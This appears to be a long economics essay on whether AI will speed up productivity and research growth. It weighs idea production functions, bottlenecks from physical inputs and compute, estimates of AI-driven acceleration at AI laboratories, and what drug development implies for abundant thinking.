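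Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and equipment would cost to replace, and the excess is larger at companies with more computers, the difference may reflect training and redesign. High share prices can also reflect market power or optimism, so the method may overstate the investment.

After this adjustment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates. The correction matters, but it doesn't remove the slowdown. Most of the gap had already opened by 2004, so the adjustment also raises growth before the slowdown.

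If the delay explanation also holds for AI, measured growth will be disappointing at first and will surge once firms have reorganised. Weak growth today would then be poor evidence about growth in 2040. AI might spread faster than electric motors did, because it runs on computers and networks that firms already have. But an explanation that allows for decades of delay is hard to disprove, so its supporters should say how long a wait without a surge would change their minds.

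### Whether AI can also do the human part

All three explanations leave open the main objection to comparing AI with computing. A computer carries out instructions, so someone has to choose the problem, put it in a form the machine can use, judge the answer and act on it. An engineer designing a bridge decides which loads to test, has the software calculate the stresses, and changes the design. The calculation now takes seconds instead of weeks, but the engineer's part takes about as long as before. Cheap computing therefore greatly increased one input, while its complement, human thought, grew only as fast as the number of trained people. If AI can choose the loads, read the results and revise the design, it replaces the input that limited the gains from computing.

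This objection affects each explanation differently. In the weak-links explanation, the share of spending affected rises from 3–4.5% for IT to the third of GDP that Jones and Tonetti assigned to automatable cognitive labour. In the uneven-innovation explanation, AI could do research for the industries that have fallen behind, whereas earlier computers mainly helped existing researchers. In the delay explanation, AI could plan much of the reorganisation, but owners would not replace a serviceable factory any sooner unless the new one was worth the cost.

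The larger share could allow much faster growth. Suppose AI could already do that third of the economy's work at today's cost, and its productivity then doubled every two years, as that of computers did. With σ at 0.5 and the other tasks unchanged, output would be 11% higher after one year, 38% higher after five and 48% higher after ten, close to the ceiling of 50%. The figure of at most one percentage point a year for computing reflects how little of the economy's spending went to IT, so it is not a reason to expect the same limit for AI. Still, the record of computing is a reason not to infer faster growth from falling prices alone.

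Defenders of the comparison can argue, as Clancy does, that people move on to whatever machines can't yet do. Compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, replaced much of the tedious work of programming, and search engines replaced many trips to the library. AI would break this pattern only if it took over nearly all the steps in the work, including those that become important only once the present ones are automated. In November 2026, the best models in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work could not yet do that.

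Jones models both possibilities. In one set of simulations, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and the growth rates marked on his chart rise from 2% to 3%. In the other, every task improves at the pace of computer chips, and the marked rates rise from 2% to 13%. We can't tell from the history of computing which set to believe, because only the chips improved at that pace.

Much also depends on whether AI improves research itself. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, with the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects on growth lasted longer. A microscope produces little by itself, but it helps scientists make discoveries as long as there is something new to see.

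## Whether more research effort means faster technological progress

A microscope still needs a scientist to use it, but AI might do the scientist's work too. The strongest argument for much faster growth starts from that possibility. How much it would speed up Besiroglu's loop between workers and ideas depends on how much progress the extra research produces.

### The idea production function

Economists relate research effort to progress with an idea production function. A common form is

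$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where A is the level of technology, usually measured by TFP, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponents λ and β stand for two ways in which research yields less and less.

If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, partly because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. At λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers produce about 32 times the pace. If β is positive, each advance makes the next one harder because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, which is called the fishing-out effect.

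The best-known evidence for fishing out is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises the results for the whole economy, where the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the pace of technological progress stayed roughly the same.

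Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The two effects are hard to separate in the history of the whole economy, so the 0.75 is an assumption. If λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, research effort has to rise about ninefold every time technology doubles to keep the growth rate from falling. Those values also imply that if effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year.

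Growth could still accelerate, because it has needed an ever larger research workforce and AI could enlarge that workforce enormously. The stepping-on-toes effect might also be weaker for AI, because copies of an AI researcher would all be equally able. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent effect to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew.

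However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that adding up researchers, as the standard model does, implies that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. Even a thousandfold gain in efficiency helps little if AI can't do the hardest part of the job.

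### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, avoid part of this problem by measuring progress only from the point when AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. They argue that the next ten years would probably bring at least as much technological progress as a hundred ordinary years. At that pace, if the first nonstop flight across the Pacific had happened in late 1925, astronauts would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has forecast something similar for biology.

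Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The thinking that AI can supply grows many times faster, because developers keep adding chips and getting more out of each chip. Once AI does about as much research thinking as people do, the total therefore starts to grow at AI's pace. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, a shortage of power has by then stopped developers from training models on more computing power. Even so, the computing power for running models doubles every year and the software becomes 2.5 times as efficient, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year. Over the decade, that is a rise of about ten-millionfold. (A later passage in their paper says ten-billionfold, which doesn't match their own table.)

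In the idea production function with λ = 0.75, tenfold faster progress takes about 22 times the research effort. The difficulty of finding new ideas would also rise ten times as fast, so effort would have to keep growing by 40% a year to maintain that pace. After ten years it would be about 620 times its original level. If effort instead grew at a steady rate, without the initial jump, it would have to double every year, reaching about a thousand times its original level after ten years.

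MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would end the decade at about 50 times its starting level, which is more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving their equation in one-year steps reproduces that figure, but solving it exactly gives 33 times, or about 280 years, which is too small a difference to change the conclusion.

### If laboratories do not multiply

So far the calculation treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse know that it isn't, and in a footnote they split research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

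$$S = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$$

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If the physical inputs stay fixed, tenfold faster progress needs

$$10^{\frac{1}{0.7\times 0.75}} \approx 80$$

times the cognitive effort, compared with about 22 times if physical inputs did not matter. That is a small price when the supply is growing fivefold a year. With the conservative scenario's ten-millionfold rise and no new equipment at all, the equation still gives about 170 years of progress in the decade.

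But this formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs, is exactly 1. A laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its equipment and technicians could make up for it with 2.7 times as much thinking. If σ is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, research effort becomes

$$S = \left(\frac{0.7}{C} + \frac{0.3}{P}\right)^{-1}$$

With P fixed at 1, unlimited thinking raises S to 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times its starting level. Since 3.3 to the power 0.75 is about 2.5, progress becomes at most about 2.5 times as fast. No amount of thinking could make up for the same laboratory's lost equipment.

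The table shows how many times faster technology would initially advance if physical inputs stayed fixed.

| σ between thinking and physical inputs | 80 times the thinking | Ten million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 4,700 | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, the decade after AI catches up with human researchers would produce roughly 18 years of ordinary progress instead of 170. The initial speed-up would also fade, because ideas would keep getting harder to find after research effort stopped growing. Unlimited thinking could produce a tenfold speed-up only if σ is at least 0.72.

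Nobody in this dispute has measured σ for research as a whole. How laboratories spend their money as thinking gets cheaper could help indicate its value. If σ is 1, cognition's share of research budgets will stay near 70% however far its price falls. If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold fall in price would cut that share to about 19%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that they expect laboratories to invest more in equipment, hire people to run experiments under AI direction, and later use robots. This is a good reply, but it makes the forecast depend on how quickly physical research capacity can be built. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold speed-up would initially take about 6.5 times today's physical research inputs. To maintain it, those inputs would have to grow by 40% a year, reaching about 190 times today's level after a decade.

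They also think AI could get far more out of each experiment. A laboratory with the equivalent of millions of years of human thought would plan its trials with great care and search old data for anything that researchers had missed. That would raise the ceiling if better planning keeps improving results, but Kording and Marinescu's excavator example is a reason to doubt that it always would.

Another reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could deliver a century's worth of progress even if particle physics and medicine made none. This is hard to reconcile with weak links, because gains in the fast fields would be worth less and less to people who still needed better medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede the difficulty in a footnote, noting that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its productivity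 rises.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a larger concession about how much research can be done in parallel. If each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, because researchers run out of work they can do without waiting for earlier results, a ten-millionfold increase in effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to about 20% a year. That is still thirteen times faster, but the calculation doesn't include fishing out, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With it included, they write, the case "no longer seems clear", though they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

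### Models in which progress pays for more research

The calculations above take the growth of AI effort as given, but in other models it results from earlier progress. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. AI can automate research in this model, but research uses the same mix of inputs as everything else, so it still needs electricians if the rest of the economy does.

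If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business, by 3.6 percentage points a year, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. Whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually take them all makes almost no visible difference for the first 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti also model a scenario in which every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points a year. In this scenario, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can reach infinite income, so this means growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

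These figures come from the March 2026 version. In Jones's later simulations, the fast scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects capable robots sooner and predicts at least 30% by then.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ. In their baseline, each 1% of growth in total output eventually raises income per person by Φ%, by way of research and automation. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, each round of the loop is larger than the last and growth explodes. They connect Φ to the data with the approximation

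$$\Phi \approx \frac{\hat\psi_\ell + \dfrac{x_0}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

where ψ̂_ℓ is how fast people get better at their tasks (0.5% a year), x₀ is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year (1.7%), and g_Y is the growth of total output (3%). With σ at 0.3, this gives about 1. The full model gives 0.95 for American business and 2.06 for the computer scenario.

A Φ of 0.95 implies that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, even in the scenario that continues past trends, but so slowly that nobody alive today would see it. This result also depends heavily on the assumptions. In the approximation, raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, which makes growth explosive. Keeping σ at 0.3 but halving the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT, lowers Φ to 0.57, which implies long-run growth of 1.3% a year. Their prediction of a slow start is much better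 supported than any prediction of the long-run growth rate.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that progress could be much faster. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one speeds up research in others. For example, better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. Progress also raises economic output, which finances more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

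With the earlier values of λ and β, research effort has to rise ninefold each time technology doubles to keep progress at the same pace. If a doubling of technology made each AI researcher four times as productive, and the extra income paid for three times as many of them, research effort would rise twelvefold and the next doubling would come sooner than the last. Neither effect would be enough alone. These numbers are only an illustration, since software has its own rate of diminishing returns.

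In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, income becomes infinite within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

Much of the gap between six years and several decades comes from the models' starting assumptions. Davidson and colleagues begin with software research fully automated, while Jones and Tonetti simulate how long automation takes and do not let research get ahead of the rest of the economy. Someone who expects AI to do all software research by 2030 could accept the logic of both models and still side with Davidson and colleagues. They would also have to believe that software research can keep accelerating without a matching increase in computing power, and that better software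 substantially speeds up the rest of the economy.

The two models also use data from different periods. Jones and Tonetti rely on American data since 1950, a period in which machines took over tasks gradually. The trends in AI progress are more relevant to software but cover only a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for further work to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included, and to measure what research yields when the economy is not growing steadily. Estimates of β come from a century of fairly steady growth, so applying them to a sudden thousandfold rise in effort means extrapolating far beyond the data.

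### What the slow forecasts leave out

Coey thinks Jones and Tonetti have described past automation well but left out what is new about AI. Their model has a single stock of ideas, so an advance in AI counts the same in it as an advance in tractor design, and the model can't represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else.

The single stock also prevents inventors in the model from aiming their research at weak links, which Coey says real firms would do. But real inventors have had growing reasons to do this for a century, and the historical automation rate already includes whatever effect their efforts had. Aimed research would change the forecast only if AI made it more effective than it used to be, not just more profitable.

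Coey would also add digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model, as a third way of doing each task alongside people and ordinary machines. Their number would grow with investment, so output would depend less on the slow growth of the human workforce. In one sense the model already includes them, since machines can replace people completely in any task where machines are cheaper. But in the model machines take over tasks one after another along a fixed curve, whereas a digital worker able to learn any office job might take over a large group of tasks within a few years. That would shorten the transition considerably, though people would still do physical work such as an electrician's.

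Coey's remaining objection is that AI might change the idea production function. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, each discovery might make later ones easier instead of harder. If it helps them choose better experiments and avoid duplication, λ might rise. Raising λ from 0.75 to 1 would cut the effort needed for a tenfold speed-up from 22 times to ten. But with fixed physical inputs and σ = 0.5, the same change would raise the maximum speed-up only from 2.5 times to 3.3 times, so even a large improvement in how researchers divide their work matters less than the choice of σ.

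### Whether ideas are really harder to find

The models above assume that researchers find it harder to keep technology advancing as the easy ideas run out. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to American firms over 46 years and examined separately how many patents researchers produced and how patents related to firms' growth. They found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The link between patents and growth had stayed fairly stable, but the part of firms' growth unrelated to patenting had weakened.

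If they are right, one half of the argument for acceleration becomes stronger and the other weaker. AI researchers would have an easier job without fishing out. A tenfold speed-up would still need 22 times the effort, or 80 times with fixed physical inputs at σ = 1, but that effort would not have to keep growing. After ten years, the effort needed would still be 22 times instead of 620 times. But whatever else has slowed firms down might continue to do so. If the cause is weak competition or a shortage of customers, a better supply of inventions would not remove it.

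Defenders of Bloom and colleagues can answer that a patent is a legal claim, and firms may file more of them for strategic reasons. Bloom and colleagues also measured progress directly, in chips, crop yields and medicine, and found that research productivity had fallen there too. The stable link between patents and growth is some evidence that patents have not become trivial. But a firm can grow by taking customers from a rival, which adds little to the economy, so patents could remain as valuable to their owners while contributing less to overall growth.

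The disagreement over whether ideas are getting harder to find matters for only part of AI's effect. β determines how fast research effort has to grow to sustain an acceleration, but it doesn't change the initial speed-up from unlimited thinking, which is 2.5 times at σ = 0.5.

### Research or everything else

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to accelerate growth greatly. In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research and development accounts for a modest part of economic growth, and that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs throughout the economy. More AI workers would produce more goods, and some of the income would pay for still more AI workers and machines.

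The difference between spending on researchers and spending on all workers helps to explain their view. If a country spends 3% of GDP on research and 70% of that goes to labour, researchers receive about 2% of GDP. Workers as a whole receive about two-thirds of GDP. An AI that could replace workers generally would therefore have a market more than thirty times as large as one that could replace only researchers.

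Pay understates what researchers contribute, though, because anyone can use an idea once it is found, and its benefits last, so a fair comparison has to count the extra progress. Suppose σ is 0.5 both in research and in the wider economy, and physical research inputs keep growing by 4% a year. Unlimited thinking in research would then leave technology about 14% further ahead after ten years than otherwise, while free cognitive labour across a third of the economy would raise output by 50%. On these assumptions, Erdil and Barnett are right that research matters less over the first decade. If σ is nearer 1 in research than in the rest of the economy, research could easily matter more.

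They also argue that AI won't be able to automate research much earlier than other work. A medical scientist designs studies and reads papers, but also supervises staff, handles samples, deals with patients and persuades people to fund the next trial. An AI system that could do all of that could also do most other jobs. One reply is that AI can speed up research without replacing a whole scientist, and that some fields need much less physical work than medicine. AI companies have a strong reason to start with their own field, where much of the work is writing and running code. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that these companies already report that using AI has sped up their internal research.

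## AI research as a test case: abundant thinking, limited computing power

Abundant thinking should speed up AI research more easily than almost any other science. Experiments are usually training runs on computers, so researchers don't have to recruit patients or wait for crops to grow. Small runs finish quickly, programs can score many of the results, and regulators don't have to approve each run.

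The scarce physical input is compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. Nearly all the rest went to experiments. AI systems that do research also need compute. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so thinking always uses some compute that could have gone to experiments.

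### Whether thinking can replace compute

How well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments and try ideas on small models before paying for large ones. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea at full scale.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of four laboratories. Their data run to 2024 and cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with one observation per laboratory per year and 27 in total. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the amount of research compute. They then calculated σ from how much more compute per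 employee the laboratories used as chips got cheaper relative to wages. The result was 2.58, which would make thinking and compute good substitutes.

But the leading models also grew enormously over those years. If a laboratory has ten times as much compute and its best model takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. In their second calculation, Whitfill and Wu therefore count experiments at the scale of the leading models instead of raw compute, and they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking would be useless without extra experiments.

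The result reverses because the two calculations use different prices. In both, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One calculation uses the price of raw compute, which fell relative to wages, so the growing share points to a σ above 1. The other uses the price of a full-scale experiment, which rose relative to wages because models grew faster than chip prices fell, so the same growing share points to a σ below 1.

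Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every laboratory in every year, which they warn could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The 10% figure for OpenAI implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio this uncertain may well have changed over time.

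The first estimate uses better data but fails a simple check. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of the leading models should not change σ, but it lowers σ from 2.58 to −0.10. Whitfill and Wu also report that the first estimate falls below 1, to 0.89, when they calculate chip prices differently.

The answer matters most if AI can replace human researchers completely. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In the idea production function, A now stands for the quality of AI's algorithms. This loop can accelerate on a fixed number of chips under either of two conditions. One is that σ is above 1 and λ is larger than β, so the added researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The other is that σ is below 1 and β is negative, so each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find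 a negative β implausible, because progress could then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

### When progress would sustain itself

Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and eight other economists take a different approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask how much one gain in AI's abilities adds to the next. Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. With compute growing no faster, progress sustains its own acceleration if

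$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

where e is the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research effort, r is the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually improves algorithms, and c is the number of ECI points that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds.

Better algorithms reduce the training compute a model needs to reach a given ability. By one measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In their calibration, Cunningham and his co-authors assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so r equals 1. Comparisons of models trained with different amounts of compute give a value of about 0.065 for c. With these values, the condition holds if e is above about 15%.

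The best available estimate of e is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them four times as productive. Productivity growth of 9% per point over 16 points gives a fourfold rise. At that rate, one extra point of ability would lead to about 0.56 of a point more, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. AI would speed up its own development, but the acceleration would fade without outside help.

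This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers raise research effort by less than fourfold if compute stays the same. But they also list a newer estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would lower the formula's threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point.

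Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. If training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating the compute used by that stage would at most double overall efficiency. Some improvements are also limited by the hardware. Software that already uses half a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. And if new algorithms help mainly in very large models, as some evidence indicates, a laboratory would still need more compute to benefit from them.

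Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the paper, discuss these and other obstacles in a research note for METR. They find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration, but the evidence that no bottleneck exists is equally weak.

### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a six-level scale. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general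 instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

These figures come from Anthropic, whose own models did the rating. The figures measure who does the work, not how fast it advances. If people still do the slowest tasks, Claude could lead a quarter of the work and barely change the pace.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the increase still implies that output per researcher has more than doubled if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. A test of research judgement may be more informative, because choosing the next experiment is an obvious weak link. *The Economics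 of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the overall pace of research, reached when AI speeds it up enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that in August Anthropic did not believe its models had reached it. In September, the system card (the technical report accompanying a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but did not claim a doubling, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

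### An outside assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by assisting people.

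According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on choices in the analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

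In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR had little faith in this figure. The employees put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

Anthropic has not disputed the main findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of them but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. However, the policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed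 much, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

METR found no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next year. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

If the estimate of 1.9 is right, σ in AI research is unlikely to be near zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts algorithmic improvement at threefold a year and growth in training compute at between fourfold and fivefold. If compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have had to become about three times as fast to nearly double the overall pace. The 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI would alone make algorithms improve about 2.7 times as fast. If researchers' salaries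 make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, as one estimate suggests, even unlimited thinking could produce that speed-up only if σ were at least 0.7.

That is a rough calculation, and compute for experiments may have grown faster than before, in which case σ could be lower. The implied rate of improvement, about thirtyfold a year, is also suspiciously high, so the index may exaggerate the change. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were only 1.3 times the old one, and a σ of about 0.53 would be enough to produce that pace.

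### Fields with slower experiments

AI research is limited by computing power, which is growing unusually quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, though this can continue only while companies can build and power enough data centres. The capacity of hospitals, laboratories and test sites grows far more slowly, so a speed-up that depends on running ever more experiments would fade sooner in medicine or materials science.

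In one respect, though, other fields might gain more from abundant thinking. Labour makes up a smaller share of costs in AI research than in research generally, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 1.5-fold in AI, compared with 3.3-fold in the average field. A modest gain in AI research would therefore not prove that abundant thinking is useless elsewhere.

The length of each experiment can easily outweigh that advantage. Suppose an AI project takes twenty rounds, each with two days of thinking followed by a one-day training run. Instant thinking would shorten it from sixty days to twenty. With the same instant thinking, a plant breeder who now thinks for two days and then waits 120 days for each generation to grow would finish twenty rounds less than 2% sooner. She would gain much more if better thinking let her skip some rounds.

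## How far thinking can replace experiments

Two well-known essays on AI and science disagree about how far better thinking could reduce the need for slow experiments.

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2008) responds to people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to solve every technical problem soon after it appeared. He accepts that such an AI could exist by 2045, but thinks that not much would happen the next day. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age from the published research alone, because scientists haven't yet collected enough of the right data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run faster than a living one, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against living cells.

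Kelly expects AI to speed up research and to ask questions that no person would. His argument rules out cures within days, but it gives no reason to expect a twofold speed-up rather than a twentyfold one.

Amodei does offer a number. In 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies have no bodies, but they can direct people and control laboratory robots. He asks how much extra intelligence would add if everything else stayed the same, and lists five things that limit the gain:

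- Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do.
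- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Amodei thinks these limits would matter most at first. Later, AI might develop a cell culture that replaces an animal test, or help physicists build a bigger collider.

Amodei still expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He argues that a few powerful methods, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Biologists find roughly one a year, and he thinks AI could find them at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries come more from skill than from long searches. Many don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them side by side. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.

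The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists first noticed unexplained repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. An experiment in 2007 showed that the sequences help bacteria resist viruses, and more experiments, published in 2012, showed that one of the proteins involved could cut DNA at a chosen place. Better thinkers might have run those experiments years sooner, but they could not have skipped them. Repeated success may also owe something to good equipment and funding. Amodei calls his forecast a guess.

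Amodei and Kelly agree that experiments take time. Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make a century of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat slow experiments some minimum number of times. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, if enough work can run in parallel. If biologists spend half their calendar time waiting for results, instant thinking would at most double their pace. A tenfold speed-up would require a further fivefold gain from running more projects at once or needing fewer rounds of experiments.

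### A drug's speed and its chances

Drug development shows the difference between finishing projects sooner and finishing more of them. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) compiles typical figures for large drug companies. Phase I trials mainly test safety, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials measure its benefits and harms in many more patients.

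| Stage | Years | Share of projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 91% |

The whole process takes 13.5 years. If AI found and refined the molecule instantly, it would take nine, a third less.

Choosing better drug candidates would increase the number of drugs that reach patients. If companies start human trials of 100 drugs a year, about 12 a year eventually reach patients. Candidates are most likely to fail in phase II, often because the drug doesn't work well enough. If better choices doubled the phase II success rate to 68%, about 23 of the 100 would reach patients. Each would still take eight years from the start of human trials, and companies would have to run phase III trials for 37 drugs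 a year instead of 18.

A company could also get twice as many drugs by starting with 200 equally good candidates, but it would have to run twice as many trials at every stage, most of them for drugs that fail. Raising the success rate is therefore a much better use of thinking than designing more molecules of the same quality.

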